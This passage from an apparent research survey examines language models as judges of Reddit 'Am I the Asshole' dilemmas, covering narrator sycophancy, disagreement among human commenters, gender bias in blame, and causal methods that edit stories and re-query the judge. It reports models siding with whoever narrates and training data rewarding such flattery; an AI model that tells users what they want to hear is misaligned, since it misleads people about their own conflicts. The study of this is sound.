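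That is strong evidence that verdicts depend on the narrator, though two other explanations remain. A model that finds nobody at fault would also clear both narrators, and it can't express that view consistently if its only options are YTA and NTA. Offering the NAH label would solve this. A judge that cleared 70% of narrators at random would also clear both sides 49% of the time. To isolate deference, a researcher could give the model both accounts again with an uninvolved person asking the question. If the double acquittals disappear, the model was deferring to the user.

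Reasoning seems to reduce how much models side with the narrator. Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, audited the two-sided test and found less siding with the narrator in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The five-week project covered only one reasoning model, so the result needs repeating on current ones. How a researcher reaches the model also matters. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compares chat websites with programming interfaces and notes that companies often tune the websites for warmth and rapport. Nearly all the verdicts in this field come through programming interfaces, so they may misrepresent what an ordinary user would be told.

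Training probably explains some of the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that the datasets of preferred answers that developers use to train models reward sycophantic behaviour. In the *Science* paper's experiments, which had 2,405 participants, people trusted sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again, so a company that follows its users' ratings has little reason to make its model stricter. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got the sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

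If the judge model clears almost every narrator, its verdicts may vary too little to be useful in a causal benchmark. An edit that should reduce blame can't change the verdict on a narrator the model has already cleared.

### When people disagree

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues kept every commenter's judgment rather than only the majority verdict. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 22,451 posts without the forum's jargon and format, then asked the same model three times whether each result came from AITA. They kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from AITA. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. They reduced each judgment to "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

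Across the dilemmas, the share of commenters who agree with the majority verdict is spread almost evenly from 50% to 100%. A commenter picked at random would therefore side with the majority only about 75% of the time. A judge model with 75% accuracy on such posts would match a typical commenter, so it makes little sense to grade it against 100%.

Russo and colleagues queried ten models as many times per dilemma as there were human judgments, and calculated the absolute difference between the model and human shares of "acceptable" verdicts. The difference averaged 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. A panel that drew its answers from different models did best, at 0.22. The models matched people well on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed, but where people were almost evenly divided, the difference rose to 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.3 for the panel. This was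 because a model would often give the same answer, usually "acceptable", nearly every time.

Sampling noise accounts for a little of that rise. With 32 judgments on each side, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would show an average difference of about 0.10 on an evenly divided dilemma and 0.04 on one where 95% agree. The gap of 0.34 is far larger, so noise doesn't explain most of it. A more serious complication is that the commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged GPT-4o-mini's retellings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva later showed that changing how a story is told can flip a verdict by itself, so some of the difference may come from the retelling.

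Asking one model 32 times is also a questionable way to imitate 32 people, because its answers vary through chance in word choice rather than through different lives and opinions. To add this variety, the researchers told the models to answer as forum members of a given age and gender, sampled from the forum's users. This did slightly worse than the plain GPT models.

The explanations given with the verdicts support the same conclusion. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in them into 60 groups. The models' ten most cited values made up 81.6% of all their mentions, while people's ten most cited made up only 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. When the researchers gave the models sets of values sampled from those people cite on each topic, alignment improved by 64.3%. This method requires many human explanations, so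 it can extend a human sample but not replace one.

### A correlation of 0.95

The best-known claim that models can stand in for people is based on a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings from earlier psychological studies. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which disputes the broader claim, the scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person, and the correlation held across demographic groups.

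Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a much less favourable conclusion by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues. They had 940 people rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and compared the averages with predictions from GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, a model from the GPT-3.5 family. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too favourably and bad acts too harshly. Across the 60 situations, one model gave only nine different scores and the other gave 16, while people's averages took 57 different values.

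The two sets of results are compatible. Both studies found that the models rank situations much as people do, and Grizzard's team also checked whether the scores were right. The best defence of Dillion and colleagues is that many uses need only the ranking. A psychologist who wants 20 scenarios of increasing severity for an experiment doesn't care whether the model puts the worst one at 85 or 95. Exaggerated scores are also easy to correct. The researcher can rescale them with a straight line fitted to a modest human sample, which will pull in the extremes and leave the correlation at 0.95.

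The finding about repeated scores is weaker than it looks because it compares single predictions with averages. Averages over many people almost always differ in the decimals, even if each person uses only a few points of the scale. A fairer comparison would average many runs of the model under several prompts. Still, according to the university's account, the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different, and a linear adjustment would leave those scores identical.

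The main weakness of the defence is the wide range of the scenarios. A correlation of 0.95 leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the typical error after correction is 30 × √(1 − 0.95²), or about 9 points. That is small compared with the difference between rudeness and violence, but AITA stories are mostly quarrels of middling seriousness. If their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.78. Scenarios from published studies may also have been in GPT-3.5's training data, along with discussions of them. So the 0.95 correlation shows that the model could tell mild wrongs from grave ones, but it should not be assumed to hold for a set of family arguments.

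### What matching verdicts cannot show

In one of the posts that Sachdeva and van Nuenen reproduce, an 18-year-old with social anxiety asks her sister to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for her. The sister refuses, tells her to do it herself, and asks the forum whether that was wrong. The top commenter blamed the sister because of the possible consequences of not getting the pill. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also answered YTA, but for a lack of empathy towards an anxious person. Any measure of agreement would count their verdicts as correct, even though their reasons differed from the commenter's. Most of the seven models treated the errand as an ordinary chance to practise talking to strangers.

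Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that predicting people's moral judgments is a different ability from reasoning well about morality. They draw an analogy with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics.

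Research has mostly tested the first ability. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with some standard answer. Thirty-three collected justifications, but none checked whether the justification was the real basis of the verdict. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. AITA's INFO label would allow a simple test of this. Reddit's top comments use it on about 2% of posts, while GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemma used it on almost none of the 10,826.

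Their deeper objection is that complex moral questions seldom have a standard answer. Reasonable people disagree, and combining their opinions can produce a contradiction. Suppose three readers consider a man who didn't help his friend move house. The first thinks he promised to help and had no good excuse, so he is at fault. The second agrees he promised but accepts his excuse. The third rejects the excuse but thinks he never promised. Most of them think he promised, most think he had no good excuse, and most think he isn't at fault, so a model that matched the majority on all three questions would give inconsistent answers.

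Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it has adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. The proposal is attractive, but someone has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. By Snoswell and colleagues' own count, no paper had yet tested the acceptable-range condition in the form they intend.

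Kilov and colleagues tried to measure the missing abilities. In their first experiment, six models and a group of lay people answered questions about 12 short scenarios from published work. They had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and list any further information they would want. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, rather than grading them against a correct verdict. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

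The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that mixed the morally relevant features with irrelevant details and had no loaded language to point out the relevant ones. This time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than lay people at finding the relevant features, while the other three models did about as well as lay people. The researchers conclude that models have little of the moral work left to do when a scenario already picks out the features that matter.

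The differences are modest. The analysis uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength β and calculates the probability that the first beats the second as 1/(1 + e^−(β₁ − β₂)). Claude's −0.35 in the second experiment means that assessors preferred its list of features to the lay person's 41% of the time. GPT-4o's +0.33 in the first experiment corresponds to a preference rate of 58%.

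The design also makes the reversal hard to interpret. For each scenario, the researchers chose the best of several human answers, so the results for "lay people" reflect good lay answers. They collected new human answers for the second experiment, and if these were stronger, every model would look worse by comparison. The assessors also rated professional philosophers no higher than lay people. Either philosophers have no advantage on everyday dilemmas, or assessors can't recognise it and may partly be rewarding a familiar style. Still, a model's ability to pick out the relevant details in a messy account is worth testing separately, especially for AITA posts, whose authors rarely separate them from the irrelevant ones.

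The models were good at identifying missing information when asked to. Four of the six beat the lay people in the first experiment, and Gemini did so in the second. But a model may not notice on its own that a story is incomplete, and a prompt that demands a verdict makes it less likely to say so.

Most of these objections don't matter for testing a causal method, because the method only has to recover how the judge model itself responds. The benchmark needs an outcome that is stable when the prompt is repeated and that depends on the text in ways no researcher specified.

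Those two requirements still rule out some judges, and a researcher has to check them together, because a program that answers NTA to everything is perfectly stable but useless. Llama 2 fails both, since it gave one label to four fifths of the posts and often changed its answer between runs. A model that uses only nine scores may not change its score after an edit that should move blame by three points. If a model overlooks what matters in a cluttered story, its verdicts are still valid data, but they are less like the human outcomes the benchmark was supposed to resemble.

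## Changing one thing in a story and asking again

A judge model's verdict depends on the story, the instructions around it, the version of the model and chance. As a function,

V = f(p(w), m, ε),

where w is the text of the story, p(w) is the whole prompt with the story in it, m is the exact model version with its settings, and ε is the sampling noise in a single run. A researcher can keep p and m fixed, replace w with an edited text w′ and run the model again. Averaged over the noise, the difference between the two verdicts is the effect of that edit on that story.

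### What the second query guarantees

In ordinary data, topic and conduct confound the effect of anger. The researcher chooses the text of the second query, and the model receives nothing else, so the author's real conduct and mood can affect the verdict only through the words in the prompt. Ignorability therefore holds without statistical adjustment, and the query is an intervention, do(W = w′), as long as the question is how this model responds.

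The guarantee covers the text but not the feature that the researcher has in mind. A query that sets anger and nothing else requires two texts that differ only in anger, and an edit may easily change more. Anger also has many versions, from swearing to cold sarcasm. Each way of making a text angrier is a different function g, with its own average effect

τ(g) = E[f(g(W)) − f(W)],

where f is now the verdict averaged over the noise. Causal researchers call the requirement that a treatment come in only one version "consistency", and Guo and colleagues, who had a language model make AITA posts angrier, acknowledge that their experiment can violate it. For testing a statistical method this is tolerable, because τ(g) is a definite number once someone has fixed g. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to say that a model punishes anger.

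All the verdicts also come from one model, which limits the study to a sample of one judge. Ten thousand verdicts from GPT-4 give a precise estimate of how GPT-4 responds but almost no information about how another model would. Guo and colleagues instead treat the use of a single judge as a possible breach of the no-interference rule, since its verdicts may be correlated, but separate prompts rule out interference.

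### Swapping a gender or an age

The smallest useful edit changes a marker, such as "(24F)" to "(24M)", and the words that have to agree with it. Guo and colleagues made such edits to check their judge for bias. The verdict stayed the same in 93% of cases when they flipped the author's gender and in 91% when they substituted a random age, which they took as a sign of minimal bias.

These figures can't support that conclusion. If the judge changes 7% of its verdicts when it reads the identical story twice, flipping the gender may have had no effect. If it changes only 1%, gender probably matters. Guo and colleagues don't report this rate or how many of the changed verdicts favoured women. The random ages are even harder to interpret, because some must have been close to the real one.

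Comparing labels can also miss a shift that numerical scores would show. Suppose a judge's scores on the 1–99 scale average 40, with a standard deviation of 20, and a score above 50 counts as blame. If making the narrator a woman lowered every score by four points, only the stories between 50 and 54, about 7% of them, would change label.

In a much larger study, *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (October 2026) used 11,270 AITA posts about a conflict with one other person, each with at least 70% agreement among commenters. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of a male or female poster and a male or female opponent. Four judge models then decided whether the poster was at fault, and shared fault counted as blame.

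The researchers also ran 150 posts five times each and found that 90% to 99% of runs matched the majority verdict, depending on the model. To compare this with a flip rate, we need the chance that two single runs differ. If one of the five runs is in the minority, two randomly picked runs differ 40% of the time, which is twice the minority share. If two are in the minority, two randomly picked runs differ 60% of the time, which is 1.5 times the minority share. We therefore multiply the minority share by 1.5 to 2 in the second column below.

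| Judge model | Same text run twice: verdicts that differ | Poster's gender swapped: verdicts that differ | Change in blame if the poster is a woman | Opponent's gender swapped: verdicts that differ | Change in blame if the opponent is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6–12% | 6.2% | −0.9 points | 6.5% | +2.6 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 11–20% | 9.4% | −1.6 points | 12.0% | +8.1 points |
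| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.5–4% | 4.4% | −1.0 points | 6.0% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 9–16% | 17.6% | −1.1 points | 20.5% | +9.4 points |

For GPT-5 mini and the DeepSeek model, swapping a gender changed about as many verdicts as chance would, but the changes went in one direction more often than the other. Chance would change verdicts equally often in both directions. When the opponent became a woman, GPT-5 mini changed 2,263 verdicts from acquittal to blame and only 447 from blame to acquittal. The direction of the changes is therefore far better evidence of bias than their number, which alone would make both models look unbiased.

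The bias also depended more on the opponent than on the poster, the person being judged. In one post, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts the degree will repay the rent and debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

Sharma and colleagues report that a female opponent multiplies the odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2. Their regression gives each post its own starting level, so these odds ratios apply to a single post, not the whole collection. Most posts start so close to certain acquittal that even a ninefold increase in the odds rarely changes the verdict. For a male poster judged by GPT-5 mini, a female opponent raised the share blamed from 14% to 23%, multiplying the overall odds by only 1.8.

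On 15% of the posts, the models also rated the opponent from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sympathy and harm suffered. These ratings showed the same pattern as the labels but depended less on each model's threshold for blame. All four models rated female opponents 0.42 to 0.50 points higher for sympathy, including the DeepSeek model, which blamed only 4% of posters and so had few verdicts to change.

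Even this edit changes more than the gender of one person. To keep straight couples straight and gay couples gay, the rewriting instructions also require changing the gender of the poster's partner when the poster's changes, unless the partner is the opponent. If a man with a pregnant wife becomes a woman, she becomes the pregnant one, and the wife's complaints of exhaustion become the narrator's own. The narrator may then earn sympathy for a reason other than her gender. When the opponent is a romantic partner, the swap turns a straight couple into a gay one or the reverse. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts without romantic partners. The effect of the opponent's gender persisted in all four models, though the largest estimate fell from 2.22 to 1.44 on the log-odds scale. The effect of the poster's gender remained significant in three.

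Some edits also failed. In a check of 50 rewrites, the poster had the intended gender in 92% and the opponent had it in all of them. These failures make the two versions of a story less different than intended, which could shrink the measured effect of the poster's gender by up to about a sixth. They are too rare to explain why the opponent's gender mattered several times as much.

The swap leaves the situation unchanged, so it measures only the direct effect of gender, which Betti and colleagues had to approximate by matching similar posts. It also keeps age fixed, unlike the first benchmark. The effect of the opponent's gender had the same sign in every model, but its size varied almost fourfold, so an estimate from one model is a poor substitute for measuring the effect in another.

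### Choosing between people is a different test

Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, used emergency dilemmas rather than stories of this kind to study protected attributes, such as race and disability. They gave nine models four dilemmas in which only one of several people could be rescued, or one had to be sacrificed. In one dilemma, three people are in the sea and the boat has room for one more. The prompt describes them only by an attribute, such as their ages (8, 35 and 70). The experiment produced 50,400 responses, covering seven groups of attributes and their 21 pairings.

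Overall, the models favoured people described as good-looking, disabled, black or modestly dressed, but their choices varied with the emergency. When someone had to leave a sinking hot-air balloon, the models most often picked the person in luxury clothes or the 70-year-old. When a car with failed brakes had to hit someone, they most often picked the modestly dressed person or the child.

These frequencies don't measure the effect of an attribute on a verdict. A forced choice makes a tiny preference look large, because a model that assigns two people values of 50 and 51 may pick the second every time. In an AITA story, the same preference would move the score by a single point. The prompt also puts the attributes side by side, which makes it obvious that the test is about them. Xu and colleagues counted preferences only among replies that named an attribute, so if a model declined eight times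 out of ten, its preference is based on two answers. They also used one fixed wording for each emergency, which they list as a limitation. The results are good evidence that models discriminate when forced to choose, but they don't show whether a model would judge a disabled narrator differently in an ordinary quarrel.

### Swapping the comment beside the story

A researcher can also leave the story unchanged and vary what accompanies it. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues showed GPT-4 each AITA post twice, once with its top comment and once with a random one. They coded the verdict as 1 if GPT-4 blamed the post's author (YTA or ESH) and 0 if it didn't. This design avoids rewriting errors because no model rewrites any text.

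In one example, the poster spilled beer on people near the front at a punk concert. The writer of the top comment argued that the poster should have moved aside or put the drink down, and GPT-4 answered YTA. It answered NAH when given a random comment instead, whose writer wasn't sure what was normal at such concerts. In another example, the poster threw out four bags of doughnuts that their diabetic parents had bought. GPT-4 blamed the poster with either comment, although the writer of the random one disagreed. The post ends with a later note in which the poster accepts the blame, so the choice of comment was unlikely to change the verdict.

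Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether people follow mainstream opinion. Swapping top and random comments can't isolate that, because top comments may also be longer or better argued. They suggest instead showing the same comment twice, described once as top-ranked and once as low-ranked, so that only its claimed popularity differs.

Giving both versions a comment was the right choice, because extra text alone can affect a verdict. When Shaw and colleagues compared unpleasant passages with neutral ones instead of with no passage, the rise in Gemma 3 4B's probability of blaming everyone shrank from 7.1 to 4.45 percentage points, so more than a third of the apparent effect came from adding any passage at all.

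### Rewriting the whole story

Anger isn't a marker that anyone can swap, so Guo and colleagues had a language model rewrite the posts. Their method, CausalDANN, is for an analyst who has texts and outcomes but can't observe what would happen to altered texts. A company might want to know, for instance, whether calmer posts would attract fewer replies. The method defines the treatment as the rewriting itself and estimates

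ATE = E[Y(g(W))] − E[Y(W)],

where W is an observed text, g(W) is the rewritten version and Y is the outcome. The observed side of the comparison is available. For the other side, the analyst trains a predictor on the observed texts and applies it to the rewritten ones.

A predictor trained on ordinary posts may do badly on much angrier ones. CausalDANN tries to prevent this with adversarial training, which involves three components:

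- An encoder, based on BERT, turns each text into a list of numbers.
- An outcome predictor uses those numbers to guess the verdict. It learns only from observed texts, since the rewritten ones have no verdicts.
- A domain classifier uses the same numbers to guess whether a text is observed or rewritten.

The classifier tries to guess correctly, while the encoder learns to make its task impossible. The encoder's loss is

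L = L_outcome − λ·L_domain,

so it falls when the verdicts are predicted well and the classifier does badly. In theory, the encoder then keeps what matters for the verdict and drops superficial signs of rewriting.

Anger itself distinguishes the two sets of texts. If the encoder succeeded completely, both sets would produce the same distribution of numbers, so the predictor would give them the same average verdict and the estimated effect would be zero, whatever the true effect. The method therefore depends on the encoder not succeeding completely. In the published settings, λ starts at zero and never exceeds about 0.4, so the outcome always has the larger weight.

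### The anger experiment

To check the estimates, Guo and colleagues asked a language model for the missing verdicts. For the anger experiment, they asked Claude for two versions of the post, one that expressed much more anger and one that was simply rephrased, both with the meaning, style and structure unchanged. They used the rephrased post as the control instead of the original so that any effect of Claude's prose would be present in both versions.

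This is a sensible precaution, but the published examples show that it only partly worked. In one post, a student has learned that a girl isn't interested in the student's roommate and wonders whether to tell him. The rephrased version is stiffly formal and uses the phrase "amorous sentiments". In the angry version, the narrator calls the roommate a moron and insults their friends as well. Claude answered NTA to the rephrased version and ESH to the angry one. A reader might blame the angry narrator for despising a friend, which the narrator of the original post didn't do. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing a formal narrator with an abusive one. Guo and colleagues concede that the rewriting may also raise toxicity.

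Claude was also the judge. Their paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rewriting model, but the printed code calls the older Claude 3 Sonnet for both the rewriting and the verdicts. Elsewhere the paper attributes this experiment's verdicts to GPT. A judge may react differently to prose like its own, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept their rewriting model off the panel of judges. Because Claude wrote both versions, a constant preference for its own style would cancel out, but a preference that varied with tone would not. For example, Claude might recognise the formal version as its own work more readily than the abusive one.

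None of this invalidates the benchmark, because the true effect is defined by the judge's paired verdicts. But Guo and colleagues should have called the treatment "Claude's angry rewriting" rather than "anger".

### How well the estimators did

The table gives the average error in the estimated ATE over five runs. The first experiment used real positive and negative Amazon reviews, with clicks simulated by a formula. TextCause, an earlier method, had an advantage because it was also given outcomes for treated texts.

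| Method | Amazon reviews | AITA comments | AITA anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCause | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| BERT without adversarial training | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 27.29 | 3.43 | 154.61 |
| Doubly robust | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| CausalDANN | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| CausalDANN with doubly robust correction | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Plain BERT does exactly as well as CausalDANN on the comments. Top and random comments are so similar that CausalDANN has almost nothing to adapt to. The two methods still tied when Guo and colleagues removed their limit on post length.

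CausalDANN did better than BERT on the anger data, but the runs varied a lot. Its error was 0.05 (standard deviation 0.03), against 0.09 (standard deviation 0.07) for BERT. With five runs each, a gap of that size could easily be chance. CausalDANN also had a lower mean squared error on the subgroup effects (the CATE), at 0.01 against 0.03 for BERT.

The published tables omit the true effects, so it is hard to say whether an error of 0.05 is small. Readers can't compare the methods with an estimator that always answers zero, whose error would equal the size of the true effect. For the Amazon data, we can at least calculate an upper limit on the true effect. The formula adds 0.8 to the log-odds of a click when a review is positive, which can't change the probability by more than 0.20. CausalDANN's error of 0.09 is therefore at least 45% of the true effect, and the doubly robust estimator did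 worse than an answer of zero would have.

The Amazon test has a deeper flaw, because Guo and colleagues trained CausalDANN's outcome predictor only on negative reviews. Among those reviews, the formula makes clicks depend on product type and noise, so the training data contain no information about how a positive review affects clicks. CausalDANN's smaller error therefore can't have come from learning the effect of positive sentiment. The anger experiment is fairer, because ordinary posts vary in how angry they are and the predictor can learn from that variation.

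The errors for inverse propensity weighting are impossible for any sensible estimate. The outcome is 0 or 1, so an average effect must lie between −1 and 1, and a guess in that range can't miss by more than 2. An error of 154.61 means that the estimator left the range altogether. It was

ATE = (1/N) Σ [πᵢ/(1 − πᵢ) − 1]·Yᵢ,

where πᵢ is the estimated probability that text i is a rewritten one. If a classifier is 99.9% sure that a control post is rewritten, the post gets a weight of 998, and a few such posts swamp the rest. The usual repair is to divide the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimated mean between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues conclude that weighting is less robust, but they tested a version without this repair.

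The comments show that overconfidence was part of the problem. The classifier could barely tell top comments from random ones. A probability of 0.5 for each comment would have reflected this, and it would have made every weight, and therefore the estimate, zero. The error of 3.43 must come from confident wrong guesses.

The same design exists outside moral judgment, where its limits are easier to see. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, had a language model rewrite executives' speeches to investors along six dimensions, including optimism and uncertainty. A predictor trained on real calls then forecast the outcomes for each version. Adding uncertainty lowered its prediction of analysts' forecasts by 9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and its prediction of actual earnings by 41. Matera concludes that analysts pay too little attention to uncertainty.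 But rewording last quarter's speech can't change how much a company earns, so the 41-point drop is an effect only on the predictor and reflects what cautious language usually signals. The 9-point drop might be a real effect on analysts, but nobody has tested it by giving them the reworded speeches. In the AITA experiments, researchers could run that test by giving the judge the changed story.

### Rewriting twice

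Guo and colleagues rephrased the controls to balance the side effects of rewriting. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a more systematic correction. They studied reward models, which score replies so that developers can train language models on the better ones, but the method works for any model that turns a text into a number.

They noticed that GPT-4o corrects typing errors even when told to change nothing but a named feature. Comparing an original with its rewrite then measures the feature and the corrections together. Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. For an angry story it would go as follows:

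1. Have the rewriting model make the story calm.
2. Have it make that calm version angry again.
3. Let the judge score both rewritten versions and ignore the original.
4. Subtract the calm score from the angry one.

For a calm story, the model first writes an angry version and then rewrites that version to be calm. The difference is again angry minus calm. Averaging the differences separately over the stories that began angry and those that began calm gives the effect for each group. The ATE is the average of these two effects, weighted by the number of stories in each group.

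One of their examples is a film review full of typing errors. The feature being tested is whether the review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. The original begins with a vowel and scores −7.6. The first rewrite begins with a consonant, has no typing errors and scores −5.6. Comparing only these two would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite restores the vowel but not the errors and also scores −5.6, so the corrected effect, measured between the two rewrites, is zero.

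The correction works under two assumptions. Let T be the feature, Z everything that rewriting leaves alone, and ξ (xi) the things it may alter by accident, such as spelling. The method assumes that the accidental changes come from the same distribution whichever way the model is rewriting, and that their influence simply adds to the score:

S = A(T, Z) + B(ξ).

For a story that began angry, the expected difference between the second rewrite (ξ″) and the first (ξ′) is

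A(1, Z) + E[B(ξ″)] − A(0, Z) − E[B(ξ′)] = A(1, Z) − A(0, Z),

because the two expectations of B are equal. What remains is the effect of the feature alone.

Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more errors, the estimates from the plain comparison and the single rewrite drifted further from zero, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to it. In another test, which used review length and a program that detects positive sentiment, the single rewrite's estimate was also near zero and drifted only slightly. The correction therefore matters most when the original texts have defects that the rewriting model always repairs. AITA posts, with their slang and careless spelling, are likely to have such defects. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

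The assumptions are less plausible for anger than for vowels. A model adds insults when it makes a story angry but is unlikely to add them when it makes one calm, so this side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite and doesn't cancel. The double rewrite would have removed the stiff formality from Guo and colleagues' comparison but left the insults. The method also requires that side effects don't accumulate. If each pass makes a story a little shorter, the second rewrite will always be shorter than the first.

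If a calming edit deletes a fact, such as that someone lied, the second rewrite can't restore it, so neither version includes it. This makes the comparison fair, but both versions now describe a milder quarrel than the author did.

Additivity is another reason to use scores instead of labels, since a side effect changes the labels only of stories near the cut-off.

Some texts don't have the feature to be changed. When Reber and colleagues tried to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, the rewritten question was about folding them so that they were "annoyingly the same size". Having a model make a story calmer may give similarly odd results if nobody in the story is upset.

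### Adjusting the text from inside the model

An instruction such as "much more anger" doesn't specify an exact amount, so the rewriting model determines it. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) set the amount numerically in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, using a sparse autoencoder. This second network translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or tone.

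To steer the text, the researchers increase one feature while the model writes. If a is the model's internal activity at some point and z is the value of the chosen feature, they replace z with

z′ = z + α·‖a‖,

where ‖a‖ is the overall size of the activity and α sets the strength. They used 25 strengths between 0 and 1.2 on 900 texts from council meetings, political advertisements and Reddit comments on news stories. In their experiments the model wrote a reply to each text, though they say it could also rephrase one. The three models had seven to nine billion parameters, and the technique needs access to a model's internals, which companies don't give for their closed models.

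The strength setting doesn't reliably determine how strongly a feature appears in the text. Some features increase in proportion to the setting, some stay flat and then jump, and some hardly change. Feldman and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the feature appears in each finished text and have another model rate the text's coherence from 0 to 3. Features from the models' middle layers did best on the two measures combined. For AITA, a scale like this could show whether blame rises steadily with anger or only once the narrator becomes abusive, which a single angry version can't show.

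Steering still changes other features of the text, and Feldman and colleagues say it is rarely "surgical". Adjusting for the rest of the text using its embedding is difficult because a good embedding also contains the treatment. If the embedding shows exactly which texts were steered, the propensity is always 0 or 1 and the overlap assumption fails. This also explains the extreme weights in the anger experiment. A weaker embedding would avoid the problem but miss some of the unwanted changes.

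They compromise by removing the treatment from the embedding. They predict each number in the embedding from the treatment, subtract the prediction, and adjust for what is left. They also prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ is how far the unwanted features still differ between the two groups of texts after the adjustment, and L is how strongly those features can affect the outcome.

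In simulations with a true effect of 5, this adjustment gave much smaller errors than the full embedding. However, Feldman and colleagues generated the simulated outcomes from the adjusted embeddings, which gave their method an advantage. Suppose steering a text towards anger always adds swearing. Subtracting everything the treatment predicts removes the difference in swearing from the embedding, so the analysis can't adjust for it and counts its effect as an effect of anger. That difference didn't affect the outcome in their simulations, but it would probably affect a judge model's verdicts, and δ would then be large.

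Neither steering nor rewriting twice can separate anger from something that always comes with it, such as swearing. To separate them, someone has to specify a version of anger without swearing and check that the edited texts match it.

### A checklist for edits

1. Write down what the edit may change and what it must leave alone, including the facts, the conduct of everyone in the story, and the gender of partners and relatives. Remove later notes in which the author reveals the forum's verdict.
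2. Use the smallest edit that works. Change a gender marker by hand or with a simple program where possible, and keep full rewriting for features like anger.
3. Tell the rewriting model not to answer the story's closing question. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o often answered questions it was supposed to rewrite. Let it report that a change makes no sense, as Sharma and colleagues did, and then drop every version of that story.
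4. Pass both versions through the rewriting model, and use the double rewrite on at least a subset. If the score of a story changes after a round trip from calm to angry and back, the rewriting has side effects.
5. Choose a rewriting model that isn't the judge. Repeat part of the study with a second one, because an effect that appears with only one model's angry prose may not be an effect of anger.
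6. Have two people check at least 100 edits independently. They should ask whether the feature changed, whether the conflict stayed the same, whether anything else changed, and whether the story is still coherent and natural. Even if 50 edits are all clean, up to 6% of the rest could be flawed (at 95% confidence). For 100 edits, the limit is 3%.
7. Compare verdicts on the flawed edits with verdicts on the clean ones. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit, 94 of 100 edits passed every check. The faults in the others were minor, but a 6% failure rate is close to the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits.
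8. Compare the two sets of texts for length, swearing and formality. People who read one pair at a time can miss a small change that occurs in every pair.
9. Report flips in each direction separately, not only their total.
10. Publish the edited texts with the instructions that produced them, since together they define the treatment.

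## Building the confounded data and scoring the methods

A researcher who has verdicts on both versions of every story can find the average effect by subtracting one version's average verdict from the other's. Testing a causal method requires harder data, in which each story has only one verdict and the treated group differs from the untreated group in more than the treatment. The researcher can create such data by hiding one of the two verdicts for each story.

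### Keeping one verdict per story

Suppose there are 1,000 stories, each in a calm version (untreated) and an angry one (treated). The figures are invented.

| Topic | Stories | Blamed if calm | Blamed if angry | Chance of keeping the angry version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 600 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Money | 400 | 50% | 60% | 80% |

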